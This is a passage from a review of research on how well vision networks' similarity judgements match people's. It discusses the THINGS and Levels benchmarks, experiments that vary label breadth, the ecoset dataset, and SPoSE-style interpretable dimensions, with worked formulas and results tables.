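Probe scores also need some caution when used to compare networks, because they partly reflect the human data used to fit the probe. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that the similarity tables of different networks typically correlate at only 0.2 to 0.5 before such fitting and become much more alike after it.

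### Animals, vehicles and crowns

An average over all triplets hides large differences between kinds of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, which raises the ceiling on accuracy to 100%. They then sorted these triplets by the property that best explained why people had paired two of the objects. Networks represented animals and food well but did badly on royal objects and sports equipment, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet.

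People group a racket with a ball because of what they are used for, though they look little alike. Image-text networks and the network trained on three billion labelled images did much better on sports objects than the other networks. When VICE predicted that almost everyone would agree, these networks made hardly any mistakes without a probe, while ImageNet networks still made many. Captions might help by mentioning sports and games, but they can't be the only way to learn these groupings, because the network trained on three billion images had class labels and no captions.

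The ranking of the networks also varied by kind of object. On vehicles, ResNets trained with the cosine version of the label objective were the best zero-shot networks, and image-text networks were among the worst. With the probe, image-text networks and the large label-trained network led on almost every kind of object.

### A different pattern from distorted patches

Small, less accurate classifiers did better than large, accurate ones on distorted patches, but neither size nor accuracy makes much difference on pictures of different objects. On BAPPS, the choice between AlexNet and VGG mattered more than labels did, but it hardly matters here.

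Labels also matter more on THINGS than on BAPPS. They made little difference on BAPPS, where even networks trained on a task as artificial as reassembling a scrambled picture did respectably. On THINGS, Jigsaw, which was trained on that task, trails the standard supervised network by 11 points. Such tasks seem to teach a network the local patterns that reveal damage, but they do less to make it represent pictures of two different animals as similar. The claim that "a good feature is a good feature" therefore doesn't extend from judging damage to comparing objects.

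### Broad groups and fine distinctions

The Levels dataset, unlike THINGS, can show whether a network handles fine distinctions better than broad ones. In Born and colleagues' first report on it, in 2024, image-text networks matched people best on broad comparisons between categories. Self-supervised networks matched people best on fine comparisons within a category and on class boundaries, and networks trained on ImageNet labels matched people worst overall. But the study tested only two networks of each type.

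A larger comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues in 2025 gave partly different results. On broad triplets, the best unmodified network was the self-supervised DINOv2, which scored 57.4%, compared with human agreement of 61.9%. The worst was ViT-B, a vision transformer trained as a classifier, which scored 36.1%, barely better than guessing. On fine triplets, an older self-supervised network, DINOv1, reached 62.9%, close to the human figure of 65.9%, while the others scored between 46.0% and 57.7%. Both studies thus found an advantage for self-supervised networks on fine distinctions, but only the first study found one for image-text networks on broad distinctions.

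On class-boundary triplets, where two of the three pictures share an ImageNet category, the label-trained and image-text networks all scored between 82.0% and 93.7%, and human agreement was 89.2%. The ViT-B classifier that scored near chance on broad triplets was highly reliable on these, as one would expect from training on one-hot labels.

Labels alone are not to blame, however. Older classifiers such as VGG and ResNet were also trained on one-hot labels, and they matched 50% to 52% of human choices in THINGS. Vision transformers trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet categories matched only 37% to 42%. Something else in how those transformers were trained must have made their broad groupings worse.

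On broad and fine triplets, the networks' uncertainty was also only weakly related to people's. Triplets that people answered slowly were hardly more likely to be ones where a network's three similarities were nearly equal. The rank correlations were all below 0.19, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 on class-boundary triplets.

### Matching objects without their names

In every comparison so far, the researcher knows which network representation belongs to which object. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) removed that information. The task is then like matching up two maps of the same towns with the names erased, which is possible if the distances between towns agree closely enough.

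Their method finds the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where D holds the distances between objects for people, D′ holds those for the network, and Γᵢₖ says how strongly human object i is matched to network object k. The sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l.

Suppose that for people the distance is 1 between dog and cat, 4 between dog and car, and 5 between cat and car. If the network has the same three distances, the correct matching has no error. Swapping the dog and the cat compares 4 with 5 and 5 with 4, for an error of 2 if each pair counts once. But if the network places the dog and the cat both at 4.5 from the car, the two matchings are equally good. The network still has the broad structure right, and an ordinary correlation would still be high, but its distances don't show which point is the dog and which is the cat.

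Takahashi and colleagues applied this to the 1,854 THINGS objects and 27 networks. The ordinary correlation between similarity tables differed little across most types of training. It was about 0.4 for both supervised and contrastive self-supervised networks and about 0.5 for CLIP, but only about 0.1 for a self-supervised network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

Matching without names paired about 20% of the objects correctly for several CLIP networks and 26% for the best one. Chance is about 0.05%. Some supervised networks reached about 10%, but no self-supervised network did better than chance.

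The most informative comparison involves networks trained on ImageNet photographs, first with SimCLR and then with labels. Two of these, with 101 and 152 layers, went from chance to about 10% after the label training. The images and the design stayed the same, so the change must come from the labels or the extra training that came with them.

Takahashi and colleagues also counted a match as correct if it put the object in the right one of 20 broad categories, such as animal, tool or vehicle. The best CLIP networks reached about 50% and the best supervised ones over 40%, while self-supervised networks stayed at the chance level of about 15%. Yet when the researchers clustered each network's representations, the contrastive self-supervised networks recovered the human categories about as well as supervised ones. A network can therefore separate animals from tools without placing the two groups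 where people would relative to everything else.

A failure to match is weaker evidence than a success, because the search can miss the best matching. Many supervised and CLIP networks also scored near chance in the main analysis. When Takahashi and colleagues instead picked the most accurate of 500 attempts, most networks trained with labels or captions reached around 10%, and the best self-supervised one reached 1.5%. They used the correct answers to choose the attempt, but they did so for every network, and the gap remained. CLIP's advantage over the supervised networks is harder to interpret, since CLIP also learned from different and often far more numerous images.

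*Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks* (Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi, 2025) also supports the result for broad clusters. Kataoka and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on 50 categories from CIFAR-100, one with labels and one without, using SimCLR. They tested both on the other 50 categories, using ten examples of each, and grouped together the categories that each network often confused. The groups matched the official broad categories about equally well for both networks, but only the label-free network had a clear group of reptiles.

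Kataoka and colleagues also compared the networks' mistakes on ten further categories with those of people who had to classify the pictures quickly. The rank correlation between the two sets of mistakes was between 0.8 and 0.9 at every layer of the label-free network and similar in the later layers of the supervised one. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and people classifying at speed may confuse two categories mostly because they look alike. Still, labels were clearly not necessary for a network to group unfamiliar categories in a roughly human way.

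### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in words, so researchers can ask them how similar two pictures are. In the 2025 study of Levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks at all three levels, but much worse than networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had adjusted to match human judgements. Learning from huge amounts of text was not enough to give these two models human-like broad groupings.

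The results are more favourable for fine differences in appearance. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. They had several models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and a ResNet-50 classifier, they computed distances between features instead.

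They built an eight-dimensional map from each set of similarities and rotated it to line up with the dimensions people use, such as lightness, grain size and shininess. The average correlation across the eight dimensions was 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.65 for CLIP and 0.54 for the ResNet-50. The difference was largest on the red-green dimension, where Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.75 and the ResNet-50 scored almost zero.

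Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how people who had learned ten types of rock would classify 120 pictures. Their formula assumes that people choose a category according to a rock's total similarity to the examples they have seen from that category, and that similarity falls off exponentially with distance on the map. GPT-4o's map explained 89.5% of the variance in people's answers, CLIP's 72.9% and the ResNet-50's 55.0%. A map made from human ratings explained 83.5%. The human map was noisy because most pairs had only one or two ratings, so its lower score doesn't mean that human ratings are a worse guide to human perception than GPT-4o is. With five more dimensions and adjustable weights, its disadvantage shrank to less than a percentage point.

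Language may not be the only reason for the order of these results, because the method also differed. The vision-language models were given both rocks at once and could adapt the comparison to the pair, whereas CLIP and the ResNet-50 processed each rock separately and could not take context into account. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this limitation with an odd-one-out task that includes a context image. It cites earlier work by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, who also worked on the rock study. He found that distances on a map can match human judgements very well if each context has its own weights for the dimensions.

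## Experiments that change only the labels or the training objective

Two published networks usually differ in design, training images and training method as well as in labels. A better test of the label explanation is to retrain a network with the same design and images but different labels. If labels shape how a network groups images, its agreement with people should change. Researchers have tried this with labels as narrow as "Dalmatian" and as broad as "living thing".

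### Dogs instead of Dalmatians

A child may hear the same animal called both "Dalmatian" and "dog", but ImageNet's labels give only the breed. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, tested whether training on such narrow labels makes networks less human-like. They trained one InceptionV3 network on ImageNet with the usual 1,000 labels, and another on the same photographs with 308 basic-level labels that cover the same categories. They then compared each network's penultimate layer with people's similarity ratings of all 7,140 pairs among 120 photographs, without fitting anything to the ratings. The network with the usual labels explained 38% of the variance in the ratings, and the one with basic-level labels 57%.

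Peterson and colleagues downloaded the narrow-label network already trained but trained the basic-label one themselves, so the gap might come from differences in training other than the labels. They then trained each network further on both sets of labels, changing only the last block of layers. The narrow-label network rose from 38% to 57%, and the basic-label network fell from 57% to 41%. Differences in the original training can't easily explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

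Peterson and colleagues raise a more serious caveat themselves. A different network trained only on narrow labels had already matched people about as well as their basic-label network did. That level of agreement therefore does not require basic labels, and narrow labels may hurt InceptionV3 more than they hurt most other designs.

The basic labels also changed groupings that had no label of their own. When the researchers sorted each network's representations into a tree, the narrow-label network's tree had no clear structure. The basic-label network's tree had three main branches, for dogs, other natural things such as mushrooms and fish, and artificial things. Dogs probably got their own branch because they make up over 10% of ImageNet. In the linear theory, a shared label pulls its members together, but mushrooms and fish shared no label here. Their grouping must come from the photographs,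 and the labels only determined whether it became prominent.

Peterson and colleagues then tested whether the groupings carry over to new cases as people's do. In an earlier experiment by the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, people who saw one Dalmatian called a "dax" often accepted other breeds as daxes too. After three Dalmatians, they accepted other breeds less often. To simulate this, the researchers scored each test picture q by its distance d from the average c of n examples:

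g(q) = e^(−n d(q, c)) / Σⱼ e^(−n d(qⱼ, c))

If another Dalmatian lies at distance 0.5 and a poodle at 1.5, the poodle's score is e⁻¹ = 0.37 of the Dalmatian's after one example and e⁻³ = 0.05 after three. If the poodle lay at 3.5, its score would be only 0.05 of the Dalmatian's after a single example. The narrow-label network behaved more like this second case and hardly extended the word to other breeds, while the networks with basic labels extended it much as people do. The narrowing after three examples is less informative, because it comes from the n in the formula and not from anything the networks learned.

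### Mammals, fruit and vehicles

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, compared training on basic labels with training on broader, superordinate ones. They chose 30 basic categories from ImageNet, such as lion and banana, which fall into ten superordinate categories, such as mammal and fruit. They trained four small networks of the same design on the same photographs. One network received only basic labels and one only superordinate labels. The other two received both sets, one starting with the basic labels and the other with the superordinate labels.

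To compare the networks with people, Ahn and colleagues collected 9,697 odd-one-out answers from 51 online workers. When two of the three objects shared a superordinate category, as with a lemon, an orange and a minivan, the three networks that had learned superordinate labels matched about 90% of answers. The basic-only network matched 87%, and the best possible score was 92%. Training on superordinate labels nearly guarantees this result, because the lemon and the orange share the label "fruit".

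The other triplets are a better test. When all three objects came from different superordinate categories, such as an orangutan, a minivan and a lemon, no label gave the answer. The superordinate-only network matched 63% of choices and the basic-only network 59%, a reliable difference, though both were far below the ceiling of 80%. Basic labels gave no clear advantage even when all three objects came from the same superordinate category, such as three fruits. The basic-only network scored 56% on these triplets, the superordinate-only network 59%, and the two networks that had learned both kinds of label 62%. These differences weren't statistically reliable, which is unsurprising with only ten such triplets.

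The networks ranked differently when compared with brain recordings. Ahn and colleagues used scans of three people who had viewed two pictures from each of the 30 categories, and correlated the similarities between brain responses with those in the networks. The average correlation was 0.54 for superordinate labels followed by basic ones, 0.50 for the reverse order, 0.50 for basic labels alone and 0.42 for superordinate labels alone. Only the difference between the highest and the lowest was reliable. Training on superordinate labels alone therefore improved the match with people's choices but, if anything, worsened the match with brain responses.

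### From two classes to a thousand

If broad labels help, one might ask how broad they can get. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, retrained AlexNet on just two classes, living things and artefacts, and on 19 intermediate ones such as bird and container. Their standard of comparison was WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from broad to narrow and from which ImageNet takes its categories. WordNet similarity depends on how far down the tree two words separate:

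similarity = 2N / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the depths of the two words and N is the depth of the narrowest category that contains both. If dog and cat both lie at depth 10 and "carnivore" at depth 8, their similarity is 16/20 = 0.8.

The ordinary 1,000-class AlexNet agreed with WordNet fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56 overall, 0.70 among living things and 0.41 among artefacts. The correlation was already 0.60 after one pass through the training images, when the network classified only 8.9% of new photographs correctly, compared with 51% at the end. Relations among 19 broad groups had levelled off by then, while relations within groups, such as that between a crane and a flamingo, took about 40 passes to level off. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order, broad before fine, for linear networks.

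Huang and colleagues also ruled out the simple explanation that the structure arises because related objects often appear together. They turned everything in the photographs white except a single object and trained AlexNet again. Its category similarities still correlated at 0.83 with those of the standard network.

Retraining on fewer classes left the first four layers almost unchanged but made the later layers coarser. In the last of the original layers, similarities in a 1,000-class version had a correlation of 0.89 with those in the 19-class network and 0.65 with those in the two-class network, which had lost most of the nested structure. Huang and colleagues compared these retrained networks only with the 1,000-class one, not with WordNet or people's judgements, so the correlations don't show whether retraining made the similarities more or less like people's.

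Mehta and Bonner found something similar in a much larger experiment, in which they varied the number of classes from 2 to 64. Kumar and colleagues' subsets of ImageNet classes also contained fewer photographs, which made their effect hard to interpret. Mehta and Bonner avoided this problem by keeping all the photographs and regrouping them. They took an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the direction along which its representations of the photographs vary most. Splitting the photographs at the median along this direction gives two classes, a split along the next direction gives four, and a third split gives eight. Each of the eight classes contains well over 100,000 very different photographs, and a label carries three bits of information, compared with about ten bits when there are 1,000 classes.

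They then trained AlexNet-style networks from scratch on these classes, three for each setting, and compared them with the THINGS similarities. Networks trained on just eight classes matched people better than the 1,000-class network and every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv3. Networks that learned broad classes from only 10,000 photographs also beat the 1,000-class network, which was trained on about a million. The pattern was similar in newer designs, namely ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer.

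This is the strongest evidence that the breadth of the labels matters, but the THINGS measure favours broad labels. Most pairs in THINGS come from different broad groups, so a network can score well by separating animals, food and vehicles even if it blurs the differences among birds. Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network did better on 82% of individual objects and in all ten broad groups, but each object's score depended on its similarity to all the other objects, most of them from other groups. A robin could therefore score well mainly because the network separates it from tools. The researchers accept that a network can't learn to recognise finer categories from a handful of broad classes alone.

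The eight-class network differs from a 1,000-class network with the detail removed, though. When Mehta and Bonner kept only the main directions of variation in the 1,000-class network, its match with brain recordings still differed from that of the broad-class networks.

### Whether broad labels need a human meaning

CLIP learned from captions, so classes derived from it may reflect what people wrote. Mehta and Bonner therefore also defined eight classes by hand, based on whether each ImageNet category is natural or artificial, fits in the hands, and belongs indoors or outdoors. A large language model sorted the categories, and people checked the results. The network trained on these classes matched THINGS similarities better than the 1,000-class network did, but slightly less well than the network trained on CLIP's classes.

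Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends when they derived classes from DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions. Broad classes can therefore be useful even if no person assigned or described them. Classes derived from raw pixels gave a poor match with the brain, however, so not every set of classes works. These results fit the idea that the images themselves contain the right groups, and that training on broad classes gives those groups more weight.

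One of Ahn and colleagues' controls is harder to reconcile with the other findings. They trained a network on deliberately meaningless broad labels, one of which covered flutes, lemons and lions, and then on the 30 basic labels. At times it matched brain responses and recognised altered pictures about as well as the network that had started with real superordinate labels. Ahn and colleagues conclude that coarse labels help in general, but that claim is too broad for similarity judgements. Their network could undo the arbitrary groups in its second stage of training, and they don't report its odd-one-out choices. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, which had no such stage, arbitrary labels left dogs closer to aeroplanes than to cats.

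### The dispute over ecoset

Another approach is to choose categories that matter to people. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues built the ecoset dataset for this purpose in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (2021). They ranked English nouns by how often they occur in film and television subtitles and how concrete people judge them to be, then kept the top-ranked basic-level categories that had at least 700 images. The resulting 565 categories, with over 1.5 million photographs, include "man", "woman" and "child", whereas the usual ImageNet set has no category for people.

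Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of AlexNet on each collection, and ten copies of vNet, a network whose successive layers take in larger areas of the picture, as successive stages of the human visual system do. They compared the networks with people's arrangements of 92 pictures. In the final layer, AlexNet captured 6.8 percentage points more of the explainable variance when trained on ecoset, and vNet captured 5.7 points more. vNet's later layers still benefited when both collections had 565 categories of matching sizes. The researchers call the gains "modest". The photographs changed along with the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

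The 2022 comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues favoured ImageNet instead, and a linear probe also helped ecoset networks less than it helped ImageNet networks of the same design. In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the comparison on Levels, with these percentages of matching choices:

| Network | Broad: ecoset | Broad: ImageNet | Fine: ecoset | Fine: ImageNet | Class boundary: ecoset | Class boundary: ImageNet |
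|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.8 | 38.4 | 44.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 49.8 |
| VGG-16 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 63.9 | 91.9 |
| Inception v3 | 45.9 | 36.1 | 49.6 | 35.8 | 70.4 | 82.3 |

In Muttenthaler and colleagues' figures, ecoset and ImageNet networks each score higher in six of the twelve comparisons, which doesn't support their statement that ecoset networks did worse in most settings. Ecoset is ahead for three of the four designs on broad comparisons. ImageNet is ahead for three of the four on class boundaries, where it has an obvious advantage because the test uses ImageNet's own categories. Inception v3, the design that improved so much with basic labels in 2018, scores almost ten points higher on broad comparisons when trained on ecoset.

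They suggest that ImageNet networks match people better because ImageNet has more classes. This is hard to reconcile with Mehta and Bonner's later finding that training on eight classes can give a better match than training on 1,000.

A likelier reason for the disagreement is the choice of test pictures. Of the 92 pictures in Mehrer and colleagues' test, 24 show human faces or bodies, which ecoset has labels for and ImageNet doesn't. In brain data for the same pictures, they found that ecoset helped more with people and animals than with inanimate objects. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) reports that a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet predicted human judgements of transport and furniture better than one trained on ecoset. Neither collection seems to produce more human-like similarities in general.

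### Mixing labels with learning from images alone

One can also keep the labels and change how much training depends on them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* does this with a classifier whose scores serve two purposes. For a picture x, let f(x, y) be the network's score for class y. The probability of the class is

p(y | x) = exp f(x, y) / Σₖ exp f(x, k),

as in any ordinary classifier, while the sum in the denominator also measures how probable the picture itself is. Suppose that one picture scores 3 for dog and 1 for cat, and another scores 1 and −1. Both have an 88% probability of showing a dog. The sums are 22.8 and 3.1, however, so the network treats the first picture as about seven times as probable.

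Training then maximises

α c L_G + (1 − α) L_D,

where L_D rewards correct labels, L_G rewards giving high probability to real photographs, and c keeps the two on a similar scale. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 training ignores the labels. The researchers trained networks at 11 values of α with the design and data fixed, and compared them with people on six benchmarks. The best match always fell between the two extremes. It was at about 0.6 for the distorted patches in BAPPS, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.3 for using the same parts of a picture as people do. The highest value was 0.8, on a test of whether the network is unsure about the same small photographs as people.

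The gloss result also shows why it is important to hold the design fixed. In an earlier study by Storrs and colleagues, a label-free network predicted people's gloss judgements better than a classifier did. With the design held constant, the pure classifier predicted these judgements better than the network that ignored labels.

Chance could explain why a mixed setting won on all six benchmarks. Nine of the 11 settings are mixtures, so randomly chosen winners would all be mixtures about 30% of the time. Several benchmarks also score the network's class answers, which puts the network at α = 1 at a disadvantage because it never learned the classes. It is more informative that the pure classifier never came first, which suggests that labels alone discard something people use. None of the benchmarks measures how similar different objects are, so they don't show whether a mixture would bring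 the dog closer to the lizard.

### Children and networks with few labels

More labels don't necessarily make a network pick out the property that people would. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 children aged five to seven and a ResNet-18 learned invented categories such as "modi". Membership depended on size, shape or surface pattern. Each learner saw six pairs of pictures, with labels on one, three or all six pairs, and then picked out new members. The table gives the percentage correct when the pairs were easy to compare. Guessing would give 50%.

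| Defining property | Children: 1, 3, 6 labelled pairs | Network: 1, 3, 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 69, 88, 100 | 91, 90, 90 |
| Shape | 100, 96, 96 | 53, 69, 80 |
| Pattern | 100, 94, 100 | 68, 87, 90 |

Children learned shape from a single labelled pair and had most trouble with size, while the network did the reverse. Across all conditions, extra labels did not reliably help the children. They helped the network with shape, but when the pairs also differed in other ways, its shape score was 60% with either one or six labelled pairs. A label shows which pictures belong together, but the learner still has to work out which feature they share.

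The comparison isn't quite even. On unlabelled pairs, the network received a signal indicating whether the two pictures were of the same kind, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The children also had years of experience with objects. Qiu and Leong measured category learning rather than similarity, so their results bear on how labels work, not on how much labels improve agreement on existing benchmarks.

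### How much labels add

Having labels at all seems to affect broad similarity fairly little. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50s, training on standard labels scored three percentage points higher than the best self-supervised objective. Changing how broad the labels are can matter at least as much. It added four points on Ahn and colleagues' triplets of objects from three different superordinate categories, and 19 points of explained variance in InceptionV3. For judgements across many kinds of object, basic-level or broader labels generally help more than narrow ones.

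Narrow labels may still be better for placing individual objects. In Takahashi and colleagues' test, which matches objects without using their names, adding ImageNet's 1,000 labels helped two of the self-supervised networks. Running the same test on a network trained with eight classes would show whether the advantage of broad labels comes with a loss of detail, but nobody has done this yet.

Experiments with small networks probably overstate how much labels are needed. Ahn and colleagues' networks had about a million parameters, while a ResNet-50 has about 23 million. Label-free networks of similar size, trained on the same limited data, were far worse than the supervised ones at recognising altered pictures. But a full-sized SimCLR network trained on all of ImageNet was generally better than the supervised ones.

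Mehta and Bonner also found the benefit of broad labels in ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, so it is less likely to be specific to small or old networks. But they trained only one network per setting with these architectures, and always on ImageNet. The best image-text models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images or more, and none of these experiments retrained a network at that scale while changing only the labels.

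## Which properties of images the network and human similarity spaces share

Two similarity tables can agree closely and still depend on different properties. A network may place a dog nearer to a cow than to a car because both are animals, because both have fur, or because people often photograph both on grass. A single score for overall agreement doesn't distinguish between these cases. Researchers therefore break each similarity space into dimensions, such as being an animal or being green, and compare the dimensions.

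### From odd-one-out choices to nameable dimensions

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), the usual method for analyzing human choices. It produced the 49 dimensions that Hebart and colleagues first found in the THINGS data. SPoSE learns only from which objects people grouped together. It gives each object a list of non-negative numbers and adjusts the lists until they predict people's choices as well as possible.

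The similarity of objects i and j is the plain sum of products of their lists, Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ. The formula used for the linear probe, called a softmax, turns the three similarities in a triplet into the probability p that a person picks each pair. Fitting minimises

−Σ log p(people's pair) + λ × (the sum of all numbers in all lists),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "green", and the lists are (2, 0) for a dog, (1, 1) for a lizard and (0, 1.5) for a leaf. The similarity is 2 for dog and lizard, 1.5 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf. The model predicts that 57% of people will pair the dog with the lizard, 35% will pair the lizard with the leaf, and 8% will pair the dog with the leaf.

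The penalty makes the lists sparse, meaning that most objects have a value at or near zero on most dimensions. Every number above zero increases the penalty, so a dimension remains only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

Ruling out negative numbers helps make the dimensions meaningful. Rotating all the lists together leaves every sum of products unchanged, so without this rule many different sets of dimensions would predict the choices equally well. For example, rotating the lists above by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) for the dog, (0, 1.41) for the lizard and (−1.06, 1.06) for the leaf. The similarities are still 2, 1.5 and 0, but neither number in a list now stands for being an animal or being green. The rule excludes this solution because one of the leaf's numbers is negative.

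People name the dimensions SPoSE finds by looking at the objects with the highest values on each one. *VICE* (2022) presents a later version of the method, which also estimates how uncertain each value is and uses that uncertainty to decide how many dimensions to keep.

### The dimensions of a classifier

A network can make odd-one-out choices too, so the same method works on it. Mahner and colleagues did this with VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. They computed its choices for 20 million triplets of THINGS photographs, then applied VICE to these and to the 4.7 million human choices. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's dimensions captured 84% of the variance in its similarities, and the human ones captured 91% of the variance that any model could explain.

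Two experts then sorted the dimensions without knowing which came from the network. They called a dimension semantic if it reflected what things are, such as food or technology, and visual if it reflected appearance, such as being round or green. Some were mixed, such as "green and organic". People's dimensions were mostly semantic, with only a few mixed. The network had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. 5 of the 68 human dimensions and 6 of the 70 network dimensions were unclear.

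The difference doesn't seem to come from the raters' own expectations. A model of word meanings trained only on text predicted the dimensions rated semantic better than those rated visual, for both people and networks. The difference doesn't come from the task's instructions either. People in the original task had to focus on the object, while a network processes the whole photograph, so Mahner and colleagues gave 300 triplets to two new groups, telling one to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. Choices in the object group agreed about as well with those in the whole-image group (a correlation of 0.872) as with one another (0.874).

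Labels don't explain the emphasis on appearance. Mahner and colleagues found it in four other networks, including Barlow Twins, which learned without labels, and CLIP, which learned from captions. It was weaker in CLIP, so captions may reduce it, although CLIP also trained on far more images.

### When matching dimensions come apart

The overall correlation between the human similarity table and VGG-16's was 0.55. To find the source of this agreement, Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension most like it. The highest correlation between paired dimensions was 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the agreement, so it didn't depend on just a handful of obvious properties.

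Three standard interpretability methods largely supported the names given to the network's dimensions. Heat maps showed which parts of a picture raised a dimension's value, and an image generator produced new pictures with very high values. The third method measured how the values changed when a photograph was edited, for example by turning a white toilet black.

A direct comparison with people showed that matched dimensions did not always capture the same property. For each matched pair, the researchers looked for pictures that scored high on one dimension and low on the other. For the "animal" pair, pictures that scored high only on the human dimension still showed animals, while those that scored high only on the network's dimension showed other things, such as natural objects, cages and mesh. Perhaps the network learned to use cages as a cue because animals in photographs are often behind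 bars. Similarly, the network's "string" dimension included things that weren't string-like, possibly because they were thin and curvy.

By this report's working definition, the network doesn't quite have a human-like concept of an animal, because its grouping doesn't carry over to new cases as people's does. A person who checked only the most typical pictures on the two "animal" dimensions would conclude that it has one, because those pictures look alike.

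These differences also affect choices. Mahner and colleagues measured how much each dimension contributed to a choice by removing that dimension and recalculating the probabilities. In the example of the dog, lizard and leaf, removing "animal" lowers the probability of pairing the dog with the lizard from 57% to 15%, while removing "green" raises it to 79%. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most to people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more to VGG-16's choices.

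In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. Given pictures of a lime, a cat and a dog, both might pick the lime as the odd one out, people because it isn't an animal and the network because it is smooth and green. These matches raise odd-one-out accuracy, so it overstates how often people and networks group things for the same reasons.

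### Recovering human dimensions from network features

A network's choices show which properties dominate its distances, but its features may contain other information that has little effect on those distances. Researchers tested for such information by predicting people's 49 THINGS dimensions from the features of 53 networks, using a separate weighted sum of features for each dimension. They then used the predicted dimensions to calculate how similar the pictures should be.

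For the best single network, a version of CLIP, these similarities correlated at 0.89 with those based on the human dimensions. On new pictures of varied objects, correlations reached 0.86, or 0.81 when the human data came from a different similarity task. Combining eight networks did even better. People who rated new pictures directly on the 49 dimensions did slightly worse than this combination, and adding their ratings to the combination did not reliably improve it.

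Networks therefore contain most of the information needed to reconstruct people's broad judgements, including the semantic part. This supports the conclusion from linear probes that much of the mismatch comes from how networks weight their features. But as with the probes, the good scores depend on fitting to human data.

The method also failed on finer comparisons. When the pictures were all furniture or all fruit, the correlation was never above 0.54. The 49 dimensions come from triplets that rarely contain two similar objects, so they capture little of what distinguishes one chair from another.

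### The dimensions of language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) extended SPoSE beyond vision networks. According to Ramidi and Scharp, they compared 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the 1,854 THINGS objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model that accepts pictures and text. SPoSE gave 66 dimensions for each. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern".

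The models' dimensions aligned strongly with people's and with activity in brain regions that respond especially to faces or places. The multimodal models' choices were also more consistent with people's, according to the news agency Xinhua (2025).

ChatGPT-3.5 processes only text, so its human-like dimensions must have come from text, without any images. This makes it more plausible that captions could teach a vision network to group images as people do, but it doesn't show that captions have this effect. The dimensions are easy to name, but this is weak evidence on its own because SPoSE's constraints favour nameable dimensions. Their match with people's dimensions is stronger evidence.

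Human-like dimensions also do not guarantee human-like choices. On the Levels benchmark, two newer Gemini models matched people's choices only about as well as the better vision networks did.

### Finding dimensions in any similarity table

SPoSE needs odd-one-out choices, but researchers often have ratings, brain recordings or network features instead. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, introduced a method that starts from any table of similarities, S, as long as none is negative. It finds a table W of non-negative values such that

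S ≈ WWᵀ.

Each row of W is one object's list, so this is the same sum of products as in SPoSE, without the softmax. To choose the number of dimensions, the researchers hide some similarities, fit W to the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. W can be fitted with similarities missing, so the method also works on incomplete tables.

Mahner and colleagues applied the method to human similarity judgements, CLIP features, brain recordings from people and monkeys, and word associations. The number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 268, and similar dimensions reappeared when they repeated the analysis from different random starting values. In simulations, the method recovered the true dimensions accurately unless they overlapped heavily.

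Their simulations also show that representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares whole similarity tables, can miss a property. If four unrelated properties contribute equally to a similarity table, a table based on just one of them correlates with the whole at only 1/√4 = 0.5 with perfect data, and less with noisy data. Testing a property against its matching dimension detected it at noise levels where RSA missed it, and the advantage was greatest for properties that contributed little to the whole table. A low RSA score for "animal" therefore doesn't mean that a network lacks that dimension.

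### Dimensions that many networks share

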